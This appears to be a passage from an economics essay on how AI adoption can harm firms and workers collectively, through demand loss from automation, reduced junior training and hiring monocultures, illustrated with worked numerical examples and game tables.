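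Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas first assume that owners buy nothing from the sector, then let them spend a share of their profits there. An automated job stops reducing sales once that share reaches ℓ/*s*. In the example this is 35/20, or 175 percent, which is impossible because owners would have to spend more than they save. If AI cost $30 a job, the saving would be $70 and owners would need to spend only half of it. But at that price firms profit even when they all automate, so there is no trap even if owners spend nothing.

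This assumes that every job is equally easy to automate. If each additional job is harder to automate than the last, some excess automation remains unless owners spend all their profits in the sector. When they spend half, ten firms behave as if there were 5.5 of them, so each takes account of 18 percent of the damage it does instead of 10 percent.

The calculation omits the $80 that goes to the AI supplier. Of the dismissed worker's $100, the firm's owner keeps $20 and the supplier receives the rest, which it uses to pay its own engineers, chipmakers and power companies. The omission is reasonable for a single industry, because those people will spread their spending across the whole economy, but it is a serious gap for a national economy. The displaced worker cuts spending by up to $70, so total spending does not fall if the owner, the supplier and the people they pay together spend or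 invest at least $70 of their $100.

### Investment as a replacement for shoppers

The money firms save on wages is most likely to come back as sales through investment. Citadel Securities put AI investment in early 2026 at $650 billion, or 2 percent of American GDP. Albrecht saw a contradiction in Citrini's scenario of collapsing consumer spending and booming AI investment, since companies build data centers because they expect to sell what the centers produce.

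This objection weakens Citrini's spiral, but it also implies a limit on how long investment can replace consumer spending. In the version of Imas's example that includes investment, investment starts at 15 percent of output. After labor's share collapses, it would have to rise above 50 percent to keep output at 100. If it stays at 15 percent, investment shrinks with the rest of the economy, and output ends at about 37. Normally interest rates would fall until firms wanted to invest as much as people wanted to save, so the trap in his model requires a floor that stops rates from falling that far.

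Albrecht lists Imas among those who used standard tools to show that the Citrini scenario is implausible, which is about half right. Imas thinks the economy is unlikely to shrink, because labor's share would probably fall slowly, rich people keep finding new things to want, and governments would step in before output fell. But he expects weak demand to hold growth below the more optimistic forecasts. He also describes a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which automation does harm in nearly the opposite way. Low wages leave young people with little to save, so the capital stock shrinks and later generations are poorer, a problem that more consumer spending would not fix.

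Citadel Securities also argued that mass automation would bid up the price of computing until people were cheaper for some tasks. This would slow the layoffs, but expensive AI can be worse for the firms than cheap AI. In the example, the trap exists only when AI costs between $65 and $96.50 a job. Below $65, automating saves the firms more than they lose from lower demand, and above $96.50 no firm automates. If scarce computing raised the cost from $30 to $80, the firms would fall into the trap.

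### Slump or boom: the central bank's part

Central banks normally respond to weak spending by cutting interest rates. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, work out what happens with and without these cuts. In their model, workers spend everything they earn. The owners of capital, roughly the richest tenth, like holding wealth for its own sake and save more as they get richer. AI lets machines take over more tasks. In the numerical example, capital's share of income rises from 40 to 43 percent and the economy can produce 10 percent more.

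Suppose first that the central bank leaves the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) unchanged. Output starts at 100. Workers earn and spend 60, and owners buy the other 40 as consumption or investment. Owners go on buying 40 because their total income and wealth are the same as before. But capital now receives 43 percent of all income, so output must fall to 93 for owners' income to remain 40.

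The table shows where the economy ends up in the long run, worked out from the model's income shares.

| | Output | Workers' income | Capital income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Afterwards, interest rate unchanged | 93 | 53 | 40 |
| Afterwards, full employment | 110 | 63 | 47 |

In the slump, workers receive a smaller share of a smaller output. The same arithmetic gives a sense of scale for Citrini's scenario, where labor's share falls from 56 to 46 percent. Output would fall 19 percent if the central bank did nothing.

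Fornaro and Wolf call the slump a "paradox of productivity". Each firm automates to cut its costs and sell more, but when all of them do so, their sales can fall. They also call it a coordination failure, which is a little misleading because reassurance about rivals would not stop these firms from automating. Capital is cheaper than labor for every task they can automate, so they automate all of those tasks whatever other firms do. The slump also leaves owners' total income at 40, where it began, so the whole loss falls on workers. Owners as a group would therefore have little reason to want joint restraint, whereas in the layoff model they would gain from it.

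If the central bank instead keeps everyone employed, the same technology produces a boom, led by investment because firms need more machines to use the new methods. Workers' consumption drops at first, since their share of income falls immediately while the productivity gains take years to build up. Eventually they consume more than they did before automation.

Inflation makes this harder to achieve in the early years. Automation reduces firms' demand for labor, so keeping everyone employed requires lower real wages. Employers rarely cut pay in dollars, so real wages fall through rising prices. Higher productivity pushes prices down, but in the simulation this effect is weaker than the upward pressure until firms have built up enough capital. A central bank that refused to accept the inflation would cause unemployment. The predicted early inflation contradicts the view of Kevin Warsh, then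 a prospective chairman of the Federal Reserve, that AI is a powerful force for lower inflation.

The other limit comes later, when the investment boom fades. Workers' smaller share then weighs on spending, and the central bank needs a lower interest rate to make up for it. In a version of the model where safe bonds start with a real return of about 0.5 percent, the required rate eventually falls below zero. The central bank cannot follow it there, a limit known as the zero lower bound, and the economy settles into unemployment and low investment. MacDonell's observation that the Federal Reserve had room to cut rates in early 2026 is therefore only partly reassuring, as the model puts the danger after the boom. (Employment subsidies would ease both problems in the model, because they lower labor costs and raise workers' incomes.)

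Fornaro and Wolf find that a technology that makes the economy more productive can still cause a recession if the labor share falls, unless policy prevents it. They do not predict this outcome or consider it the most likely one. They call their numbers highly speculative and leave out ways in which AI could strengthen demand, for instance by speeding up science and so raising the growth that investors expect.

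### Fewer dollars or fewer goods

Even if spending falls, buyers may get as many goods as before if prices fall too. In *Good Things Are Good*, the journalist Josh Barro imagines a married couple, both nurses, who keep their jobs in Citrini's 2028 scenario. They would pay less for insurance, travel and estate agents, so they could afford a better holiday, a renovated house or more weeks of summer camp for their children. That spending would create jobs in places with no visible link to AI. Barro also doubts that AI could spread through the economy by saving everyone money while its owners kept nearly all the gains.

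The layoff model is more exposed to this objection than its talk of destroyed demand suggests. In the baseline, an automated job produces exactly as much as a human one, and the price falls until buyers take everything. No goods go unsold. Suppose the 100 jobs in the example produce 100 units a day, and outside buyers spend $7,000 a day on them:

| | No automation | Full automation |
|---|---|---|
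| Workers' spending | $5,000 | $1,500 |
| Outside buyers' spending | $7,000 | $7,000 |
| Price per unit | $120 | $85 |
| Cost of wages or AI | $10,000 | $8,000 |
| Firms' profit | $2,000 | $500 |
| Units that workers buy | 42 | 18 |
| Units that outside buyers get | 58 | 82 |

The firms lose three quarters of their profit and the workers lose most of their income, just as the model predicts. But the outside buyers get 24 more units for the same money. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas measure the loss in profits and wages, which leaves out the buyers' gain. They similarly acknowledge that, when AI raises output, a measure in dollars understates the real gains to consumers. The model therefore explains well how firms can regret automating, but it doesn't establish that society as a whole is worse off.

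Falling prices help less when debt payments stay fixed and wages adjust slowly. A dismissed worker's mortgage payment doesn't shrink because insurance got cheaper, which is why the damage in Citrini's scenario spreads through the housing market. In Fornaro and Wolf's slump, weak spending leads to lost output and unemployment, rather than just lower prices, because wages are slow to adjust.

### When even a lone firm automates too much

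The layoff model's result depends on competition, because a monopolist would bear the whole $35 demand loss itself and so would keep its workers. In several other theories, firms automate too much even without rivals, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas distinguish these theories from their own.

Beraja and Zorzi's *Inefficient Automation* (2025) concerns workers who cannot borrow. With a loan, a dismissed machinist who will earn good money again in three years could retrain without much hardship, but if no bank will lend, the family has to cut back sharply in the meantime. The firm compares the machinist's wage with the cost of the machine, and neither figure includes that hardship. A planner would slow automation to protect such workers, whereas in the layoff model even a planner who cared only about profits would slow it.

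Acemoglu and Restrepo call automation "so-so" when it displaces workers without raising productivity much. A phone system that costs $95 a day and replaces a clerk paid $100 a day saves its owner $5 a day. It does little to make the economy richer, so it creates little demand for the clerk's labor elsewhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that AI development may be biased towards such uses. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, so-so automation is also the kind most likely to cause a bout of inflation.

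In other work, Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that firms aim automation at jobs that pay more than the workers could earn elsewhere. Suppose a worker earns $100 a day and would produce, and earn, $70 in the next best job. AI that does the work for $80 saves the firm $20. But the economy uses $80 worth of computing and engineering to free labor worth only $70, so it is $10 poorer. A monopolist would replace the worker as readily as a competitive firm would. Competing firms would not want to sign an agreement to hold back either, because the loss falls on the worker.

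## Junior hiring and the shared supply of skilled workers

Competing firms hire from a common supply of experienced workers, most of whom learned their trade in junior posts, doing the routine drafting, checking and coding that AI can now do cheaply. A firm that cuts those posts saves money at once, and when it later needs an experienced accountant, it can try to hire one a competitor trained. If every firm cuts its junior posts, there will be few experienced accountants to hire.

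Friebel, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations*, quote Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, who called firing juniors because AI can do their jobs "the dumbest thing I've ever heard". In ten years, he said, you would have no one who had learned anything. That is a warning about a firm's own future, which a sensible firm can take into account by itself. A collective problem arises only if other firms benefit from the people a firm trains. (Employment of 22- to 25-year-old Americans in AI-exposed occupations is 19 percent lower than if it had grown in step with employment of people their age in less exposed work, according to Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), though *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) cites other studies that find no distinct fall in junior hiring.)

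### Who pays for training

The economist Gary Becker analysed this problem in 1962. Once a worker has learned a skill that is useful to any employer, other firms will offer as much as the worker is now worth, so the firm that provided the training must match the offer or lose the worker. The firm earns nothing from the training either way, so it will not pay for it. Becker argued that training can still happen, because the worker receives the whole return and therefore has a reason to pay for it by accepting a lower wage while learning. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) quotes his statement that the cost and the return would be "borne by trainees, not by firms".

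Poaching does no damage in Becker's competitive market, because a firm that loses a trainee loses no profit. Yet many firms pay for training in general skills. In 1999, Daron Acemoglu and Jörn-Steffen Pischke attributed this to frictions that compress wages. If training raises a worker's output by more than it raises the worker's pay, the employer keeps the difference and has a reason to train. But if the worker moves to a competitor, the competitor gets that difference without paying for the training.

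Junior work has reduced the problem because it earns money while the junior learns. According to Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, a law firm can bill $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract review, and so recover the cost of training before the associate can leave. AI is also good at this kind of work.

### The leaving rate at which training stops

Training a junior accountant for a year might cost a firm $50,000 in pay and $15,000 in senior colleagues' time. The junior does routine work worth $45,000, so the firm's net cost is $20,000. If AI can do the same work for $25,000, the junior's work is worth only that much to the firm, and the net cost rises to $40,000. The firm would save that amount by cutting the post and using AI instead.

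Once trained, the accountant produces an extra $150,000 in today's money over the following years. The accountant receives $50,000 of this in higher pay, and the employer keeps $100,000. If *q* is the probability that the accountant leaves for a competitor right after training, the firm can expect 100,000 × (1 − *q*) dollars. It trains the accountant only if this exceeds $40,000, so *q* must be below 60 percent.

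| Cost of having AI do the routine work | Net cost of training a junior | Leaving rate at which the firm stops training |
|---|---|---|
| AI cannot do it | $20,000 | 80% |
| $25,000 | $40,000 | 60% |
| $5,000 | $60,000 | 40% |

The industry gains from training in every row, whatever the leaving rate, as long as trainees who leave their firm stay in the industry. If 70 percent leave, firms would have trained before AI but stop once AI costs $25,000, although each trainee would still bring the industry a net $60,000. Cheaper AI can therefore end training even if workers are no more likely to leave.

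In practice, nearly everyone leaves eventually, so the timing matters. If the $100,000 arrives evenly over ten years, the firm needs a trained accountant to stay for two years without AI and for four or six years with it, depending on what the AI costs.

### Which game the firms are playing

Suppose two such firms each have one junior post, AI costs $25,000, and a trainee has a 70 percent chance of moving to the other firm. The payoffs are in thousands of dollars, measured relative to the outcome where neither firm trains anyone.

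| | B trains | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **A trains** | 60, 60 | −10, 70 |
| **A automates** | 70, −10 | 0, 0 |

Both firms would prefer that both train rather than both automate, but neither would train even if it were sure that the other would. Firm A gains 10 by automating whether or not the other firm trains, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. The dilemma exists only when the leaving rate is above 60 percent, because below that each firm trains for its own benefit.

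In the layoff model, outside buyers paid lower prices, which offset part of the harm. Less of the harm is offset here, because the firm saves $40,000 but an accountant's extra output of $150,000 is never produced.

The table assumes that a shortage of trained staff changes nothing, which is unrealistic, and relaxing this can change the game. In a large industry, perhaps half of all trainees leave when most firms train, but 70 percent leave when few do, because firms that are short of staff recruit more aggressively. A firm then gains 10 by training if the others train and loses 10 if they don't, so the firms are in an assurance game. (This requires that a firm that stops training cannot simply hire more of its competitors' staff.)

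A shortage can also make training more profitable. If a trained accountant is worth 150 to an employer when only one of the two firms trains, a firm that trains alone earns 0.3 × 150 − 40 = 5, so training is still worthwhile. One firm then trains and the other benefits without training, though each would prefer to be the one that doesn't train. In Singh and colleagues' model, two identical firms can split in this way. The supply of skilled workers shrinks but does not run out. However, if experienced workers capture the scarcity value through higher pay, the firm's incentive to train does not recover, and the prisoner's dilemma remains.

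### Juniors who cannot pay for their own training

Becker's remedy would still work in many of these cases. At a 70 percent leaving rate, the firm loses $10,000 on each trainee, while the trainee gains $50,000 in later pay. If a junior accepted slightly less than $40,000 for the training year, instead of $50,000, the post would be worth keeping, and the junior would still gain far more in later pay than they gave up. But if AI did the routine work for $5,000, pay would have to fall to $20,000, and few people could live on that without savings or a loan.

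*Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) studies apprentices who cannot pay for training in advance and cannot simply promise to pay later (Kellogg Insight, *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?*, 2026). They pay by working for less than their work is worth, and the master stretches out the training to collect more of that payment. AI removes the simplest tasks, so apprentices need more skill before they become useful. It can also make fully trained people more productive, so that apprentices have more to learn and masters have more to earn from advanced apprentices.

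Garicano and Rayo compare a fully trained worker's output with that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the trained worker produces more than *e* (about 2.72) times as much, training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as it was before AI. Below that ratio, training gets shorter, and further advances in AI can make the career unviable.

A simplified calculation shows where *e* comes from. It assumes that a fully trained lawyer produces $300,000 a year, that everyone discounts at a continuous rate of 20 percent a year, and that the junior hands over all output until the training ends. Since the junior can leave at any time, the partner has to hold back enough knowledge to make staying worthwhile, which requires the junior's output to grow at the discount rate. Over *T* years of training, the partner collects output worth $300,000 × *T* × *e*<sup>−0.2*T*</sup> at the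 start, which is highest when training lasts five years. In that case, the junior starts with enough knowledge to produce $300,000/*e*, or about $110,000 a year.

| Output at which a junior becomes useful | Output when fully trained | Ratio | Length of training | Partner's income from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $110,000 or less | $300,000 | 2.7 or more | 5 years | $552,000 |
| $150,000 | $300,000 | 2 | 3.5 years | $520,000 |
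| $250,000 | $300,000 | 1.2 | 11 months | $228,000 |
| $250,000 | $700,000 | 2.8 | 5 years | $1,288,000 |

In the third row, the income may no longer cover the cost of recruiting and supervising a junior. The last row shows that hiring juniors can still be worthwhile if AI also makes experts much more productive.

The bargain can fail between a single master and a single apprentice, even with no competing firms. A loan to the apprentice could prevent this, but a promise by other firms to keep training would not.

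### Fewer juniors with the best teachers

Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, models the same obstacle in a whole economy. People are novices in one period and experts in the next. Novices work beside an expert, learn know-how that nobody can fully write down, and later reach that expert's level of skill. Because novices own nothing and wages cannot fall below zero, they cannot outbid each other for places with the best experts.

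A small example shows the main result. Suppose ten leading experts produce 100 each and need four novices apiece. Machines then take over half of the routine work, so each expert needs only two. The other 20 novices go to ten weaker experts, who produce 60 each and previously could not get staff. Output immediately rises from 1,000 to 1,600, before the cost of the machines, and all 40 novices still have jobs. But half of them now learn from the weaker experts, so the average skill of the next generation falls from 100 to 80.

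Ide shows that automation can lower growth and the combined income of present and future generations in this way, even if entry-level employment never falls. Novices would pay to stay with the leading experts, but they have only their labor to offer, which automation has made less valuable. The result reverses if AI saves experts so much supervision time that they take on more projects and more novices in total. Ide acknowledges that there is little direct evidence on how technology moves juniors between employers. Still, the model is a reason not to judge the supply of future experts by the number of junior jobs alone.

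### Shortages that correct themselves

Friebel and colleagues reach a more reassuring conclusion. In their model, firms have a fixed number of tasks, which seniors complete faster than juniors, and some juniors become seniors each period. In one simulation, AI greatly raises seniors' productivity in an economy that starts with 41 seniors and 43 juniors. The seniors can then do nearly all the work, so firms keep only about one junior. By the next period, some seniors have left and hardly anyone has replaced them, leaving 24 seniors, so firms need 40 juniors. After a few smaller swings, the numbers settle at about 29 seniors and 30 juniors, close to the original ratio.

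Workers who enter during the hiring freeze still lose out. They form a "lost cohort" with little chance to learn, while the next cohort benefits from the shortage of skilled workers.

In the model, a permanent fall in junior hiring can also have a harmless cause. If AI helps juniors learn faster, firms need fewer of them to replace the seniors who leave. In another simulation, raising the share of juniors who qualify each period from 10 to 30 percent reduces the number of juniors needed per senior from 7.5 to 2.5.

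The recovery depends on the model's assumption that AI makes people more productive but never completes a task without them. A firm that runs short of seniors therefore has to hire juniors. If AI could do the remaining tasks adequately on its own, the shortage would not revive junior hiring. Juniors in the model also accept low pay in return for the chance of promotion, which is Becker's solution. Garicano and Rayo examine what happens when juniors cannot afford to do this.

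### Pay, contracts and the need for experts

Firms can try to keep the people they train by paying them more. In the accounting example, suppose that paying trained staff an extra $20,000 cuts the leaving rate from 70 to 40 percent. The firm then expects 0.6 × $80,000 = $48,000 from a trainee, enough to cover the $40,000 cost. But if competitors match the raise and the leaving rate returns to 70 percent, the firm expects only 0.3 × $80,000 = $24,000. The raises then move the industry towards Becker's case, in which workers receive the whole return on training and firms have no reason to pay for it.

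A contract that made leavers repay $15,000 would also be enough, since 70 percent of that is $10,500, slightly more than the firm's $10,000 loss. Kellogg Insight mentions a similar arrangement in which apprentices agree to work for lower pay for an extended period after training. Such contracts put the cost on the apprentice, and they help only if firms can enforce them. Where firms can't, there is a case for sharing the cost across the industry, for example through a training levy.

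When workers' skills are worth more inside the firm than outside it, the firm itself bears the harm from cutting junior hiring. When Friebel and colleagues assume that seniors promoted from within are more productive than outside hires, firms fill senior posts only by promotion, so a firm that stops hiring juniors reduces its own future value.

Training can also attract staff. In the model of Singh and colleagues, firms pay the same wage for the same skill, and workers choose between them partly by how much they will learn. If learning matters enough to workers, their freedom to leave can increase the amount of training that firms provide. But this freedom shifts training toward staff who are already nearly as good as the AI, because extra skill raises their market value the most. A firm whose workers could not leave would train the least skilled most. Competition for talent may therefore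 do little for beginners.

Finally, the industry may need fewer experts. If AI reduced the profit from a trained accountant below $40,000, ending the training would be right for the industry too. In the single-firm version of Singh and colleagues' model, the value of keeping people skilled depends on how often the AI will fail, not on how well it performs when it works. Firms have to guess that failure rate years in advance, because today's juniors won't become experts until the 2030s.

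### When competitors' output sets the standard

Experienced staff can lose skills too. Singh and colleagues cite a study of experienced endoscopists who had grown used to AI assistance. When they worked without it, their detection rate for adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer) fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. In another study they cite, programmers who relied on AI to learn a new software library gained little speed on average and became worse at reading and debugging code unaided. The second result also casts doubt on the hope that juniors will learn faster with AI.

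A firm could have its staff do some work without AI to stay in practice. Suppose this costs $10,000 per worker in lost output and preserves skills worth $15,000 to the firm. If competitors skip the practice, clients get used to their faster pace, and a firm that keeps practising loses another $10,000 in business. Practice then gains the firm $5,000 if competitors practise too and loses it $5,000 if they don't, as in an assurance game. If a firm could also win $10,000 in business by skipping practice while the others kept it up, skipping would be more profitable whatever the others did, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. The type of game depends on whether clients reward a firm for being faster than its competitors or only punish it for being slower.

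Meng (2026), in *Cognitive Debt*, argues that an arms race of this kind pushes AI use above the level that is best for society, but the model's equations do not support the claim. People in the model choose without regard to their competitors' output, and the measure of social welfare does not include any harm from competitive pressure. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026) describes a force that pushes AI use down. Relying on AI erodes people's skills, which makes AI more attractive to them, but as more people use the same tools, their work becomes less distinctive and AI-assisted work pays less.

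AI systems themselves depend on a shared supply of human skill. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) gives the example of software developers who took their questions to a language model instead of an online forum. Each developer acted rationally, but their questions no longer added to the forum that the model had learned from.

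## When many firms rely on the same AI system

A company that screens job applicants with the most accurate tool on the market can expect better recruits, as long as its competitors judge applicants in their own ways. If they all use the same tool, they compete for the same applicants and overlook the same others. This is a *monoculture*, a situation in which many firms rely on the same AI system or on systems that make the same errors. The term comes from farming, where one disease can wipe out every field planted with the same crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that sharing a more accurate tool can make firms' decisions worse even without a comparable disaster.

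### Two firms and one ranking

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. A firm can have its own recruiters rank the candidates or use an algorithm that gives every user the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. The algorithm is more accurate than the recruiters, but the two firms' recruiters make mistakes independently of each other.

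Suppose there are three candidates. Two are good and worth 100 each to a firm, and the third is weak and worth nothing. Rankings place the weak candidate as follows, with the two good ones in random order:

| | First | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Own recruiters** | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| **Shared algorithm** | 0% | 55% | 45% |

If both firms use the algorithm, the first to hire always gets a good candidate. The other hires the next candidate on the same list, who is the weak one 55 percent of the time.

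If both firms use their own recruiters, the first hires the weak candidate 20 percent of the time. In the other 80 percent it hires a good one, and the second firm then uses its own recruiters' ranking. The second firm hires the weak candidate in 40 percent of those cases, 20 percent because its recruiters ranked the weak candidate first and 20 percent because they ranked the weak candidate just behind the person already hired. The chance that one of the firms hires the weak candidate is therefore 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.40, or 52 percent, which is lower than if both firms had used the same, more accurate ranking.

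The average value of each firm's hire is:

| | B uses recruiters | B uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses recruiters** | 74, 74 | 70, 89 |
| **A uses the algorithm** | 89, 70 | 72.5, 72.5 |

The algorithm is the better choice whatever the rival does, but both firms hire worse when both use it than when neither does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. A trial run would not reveal the problem, because a firm that tests the algorithm while its rival still relies on recruiters sees its average hire improve from 74 to 89. Once the rival follows, the figure drops to 72.5, and going back to recruiters while the rival keeps the algorithm would lower it to 70.

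Unlike the firms in the reverse big push, these firms gain less from a choice when others make it too. The algorithm adds 15 to a firm's result if the rival uses recruiters, but only 2.5 if the rival already has the algorithm. Economists call such choices *strategic substitutes*, and the smaller gain limits adoption. If the algorithm placed the weak candidate second more than 60 percent of the time, only one firm would use it, because the other would do better with its own recruiters. If it did so less than 52 percent of the time, both firms would be better off sharing the algorithm than they were without it. The dilemma, in which both firms adopt the algorithm and end up worse off, exists only between 52 and 60 percent.

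In the example, the two firms do best together when one uses the algorithm and the other keeps its recruiters. Their total is then 159, compared with 148 if both use recruiters and 145 if both use the algorithm. A ban on the algorithm would therefore give up most of what the firms could gain from it.

### How much the firms lose

The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's numerical examples are small. In one case with three candidates, hiring quality is about 4 percent lower than if both firms used people. In another, with three firms, each gets 0.551 instead of 0.552. Sharing a ranking makes no difference under one standard model of ranking errors. Under another, a firm can do better with its rival's ranking than with an equally accurate one of its own.

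*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves a limit on the damage. For any number of firms and sources of advice, the hires that firms make in equilibrium are worth at least half as much as the best achievable set. The proof has two cases. If other firms have already taken at least half of the best set's value, the equilibrium total includes that half. Otherwise, firms could still get at least half of that value by changing their source of advice. Since no firm gains by changing in equilibrium, their current hires must already be worth at least as much.

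A guarantee of half still allows a large loss. It also assumes that no hire leaves a firm worse off overall and that rankings put any two candidates in the right order more often than not. If a bad hire can cost a firm more than the person produces, the guarantee no longer applies. Kleinberg and Raghavan point out that sharing the algorithm can then leave the firms with a combined loss, even when other choices would have given them a combined gain.

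Accuracy can also outweigh the loss of variety. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) simulated a labor market in which language models ranked real résumés. Among the markets that used language models, firms did worst when they all shared one randomly chosen model. They did best when each used a recent model from one of several companies, even though those models' errors were more alike than those of randomly selected models.

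### The same people rejected everywhere

A monoculture can harm applicants without harming firms. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained records covering 3.4 million people between 2018 and 2022 from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants for 156 employers through online games. Among people who applied to four positions, 10 percent got a negative recommendation every time. If the decisions had been independent, with the average rejection rate of 42 percent, about 3 percent would have. Among those who applied to ten positions, 4 percent got only negative recommendations, which is also more than independent decisions would have produced.

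Bommasani and colleagues also ran a sample of 939 applicants through 495 of the company's screening models. Every applicant passed at least 52 of them. But applicants would have needed to submit 25 applications to cut the risk of failing every time below one in a thousand, compared with 10 if the models' decisions had been independent.

Part of this pattern probably has causes other than monoculture. Some applicants are weaker than others, which independent employers would notice too, and the study has no separate measure of ability. Rejections did look independent in its comparison group, an earlier experiment with 108 large American employers, but that experiment used fictitious résumés designed to be equally appealing. Pymetrics also reused an applicant's results from the games for 330 days, so one poor performance could hurt later applications.

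The number of jobs doesn't fall when firms share a hiring tool, so when one applicant is shut out, another usually gets the offer. In Kim and colleagues' simulation, the applicants who found work did best when firms shared a single model, because they received several offers and could choose among them. Employers have little reason to fix the harm to excluded applicants, because they never interview them.

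### Whether another supplier makes other mistakes

Buying from a different AI company to avoid monoculture helps a firm less than one would expect, because different companies' models often fail on the same questions and in the same way.

Kim and colleagues examined the answers of 71 models, none newer than 2024, to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected from random guessing. This rate was only about 2 percentage points higher when the models came from the same company, all else equal, but it rose by more than 5 points when a model's accuracy increased by one standard deviation. A firm that switches to a more accurate model from another supplier may therefore share more of its rivals' errors.

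Newer measurements also show that models' errors are correlated, even across model families. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) compared 15 models on a mixed set of questions. The correlation between two models' errors was 0.53 for models in the same family and 0.46 for models from different families. On a harder set, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time.

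Asking several models and taking the majority answer runs into the same obstacle. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate. The value of such a panel depends on the average correlation between its members' errors, here 0.391. Nine judges are then worth

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

independent ones, and no number of further judges with the same correlation could raise this above 2.6. Human annotators reached 5.8 on the same measure. On the Colombian questions, a vote among 15 models was right 84 percent of the time, while the best single model managed 90.5 percent.

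These tests may exaggerate the problem a little, because people also fall for tempting wrong answers and tests can contain mistakes. Chen found 17 mathematics problems, out of 330, that all 67 models in a larger pool got wrong. With models this strong, some of those apparent failures could come from faults in the answer key or the grading. Chen had already corrected an automatic grader that misjudged one model's accuracy by 26 percentage points. But a firm that wants a truly independent second opinion should probably still get it from a person.

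### When the supplier fails

By 2023, more than 60 percent of America's hundred largest companies and eight of the ten largest federal agencies used algorithms from the hiring software company HireVue. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a long outage at HireVue could delay hiring at thousands of employers. Using a different supplier protects a firm against such an outage.

Whether firms guard against this by themselves depends largely on their customers. Suppose two online shops each take $1 million a day, and each shop's AI supplier fails one day a year. If the shops use different suppliers, each loses $1 million when its own supplier fails and gains about as much when its rival's does. If they share a supplier, both close on the same day. Customers who can wait will order the next day, so the shops lose nothing and have no reason to change suppliers, even though all their customers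 go without service for a day.

If customers instead give up and keep their money, each shop loses $1 million a year. Either shop could then prevent both losses by moving to another supplier, and would do so if the move cost it less than $1 million. But since one move is enough, each may wait for the other to pay for it.

### Agents that have to match or differ

Firms increasingly let AI agents act for them. Whether it helps for these agents to be similar depends on the task. Similarity helps when two companies' purchasing agents have to settle on a common file format, but it is a disadvantage in recruiting. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which half of all applicants are highly productive and two firms' agents can study either CVs or letters, which are equally informative. If the agents study different documents, 73 percent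 of each firm's recruits are highly productive, compared with 69 percent if both study the same ones.

In their experiment, 301 people and 16 language models answered 12 open questions, such as naming a city or a color. One group could give any valid answer. A second group earned a reward for giving the same answer as an unknown partner, and a third for giving a different one. The models received these goals as instructions, without payment. The table shows how often two partners gave the same answer.

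| | Any answer | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| All pairs of models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

The models adjusted their answers in the right direction both times. They were far better than people at giving matching answers but far worse at giving different ones. In the third group, the models often wrote in their reasoning that they needed an obscure answer, but copies of the same model tended to choose the same one. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy reduced agreement by only 2 percentage points.

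Ballestero and colleagues got better results by having the models list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random. Agreement between copies fell to 12 percent, and agreement between models in general fell to 3 percent, slightly below the human figure. Using different models also helped much more here than in the tests of shared errors. Naming a city has thousands of acceptable answers, so two models can easily differ without either being wrong. Business decisions with many reasonable options, such as where to open a shop, may be closer to this experiment than to an exam, although firms should not make such decisions by picking at random from a list.

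### Trading on the same signal

Investment funds have a strong reason to differ from one another, because a pattern that predicts prices loses value as more funds trade on it. Suppose a pattern is worth $12 million a year, split equally among the funds that use it, and the AI needed to find it costs each fund $2 million. A fund using it alone would make a $10 million profit. Others would join until there were six, each receiving $2 million and spending the same amount. Adoption would stop there because the choices are strategic substitutes, meaning that each fund's adoption makes adoption less profitable for the others. The six funds would together spend $12 million on AI, which is all the pattern is worth.

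Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, build a model of this process in which a signal's half-life, in months, is

*h* = ln 2 / (θ + δ),

where θ is the monthly rate at which the signal would fade anyway and δ is the extra rate caused by AI trading. With their θ of 0.012, the half-life without AI is 58 months. They put it at 18 months when 70 percent of institutions use AI with fairly similar signals, which implies a δ of about 0.027. Crowding then erodes the signal about twice as fast as everything else does. The figure follows from assumed values, and the paper's tests use simulated portfolios and returns, so it is not a measurement of real markets.

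Lost trading profits are also a doubtful public harm. When funds compete to profit from a mispricing until it disappears, they make prices more accurate, which helps everyone who relies on those prices. As with ordinary price competition, the funds may regret competing while others benefit, although the money they spend duplicating each other's research is a real cost.

Funds with similar models can harm others by selling at the same moment. Gary Gensler, then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, warned in 2023 that AI "could promote herding" because many investors would get the same signal from one underlying model, as Ballestero and colleagues note. If each of six funds lowers the price by 1 percent when it sells, a fund that sells alone loses about 1 percent, but the last of six to sell loses about 6 percent, so each wants to sell before the others. The signal becomes less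 attractive as more funds use it, which limits crowding in calm markets. This limit does not work in a panic, because selling becomes more urgent as more funds sell.

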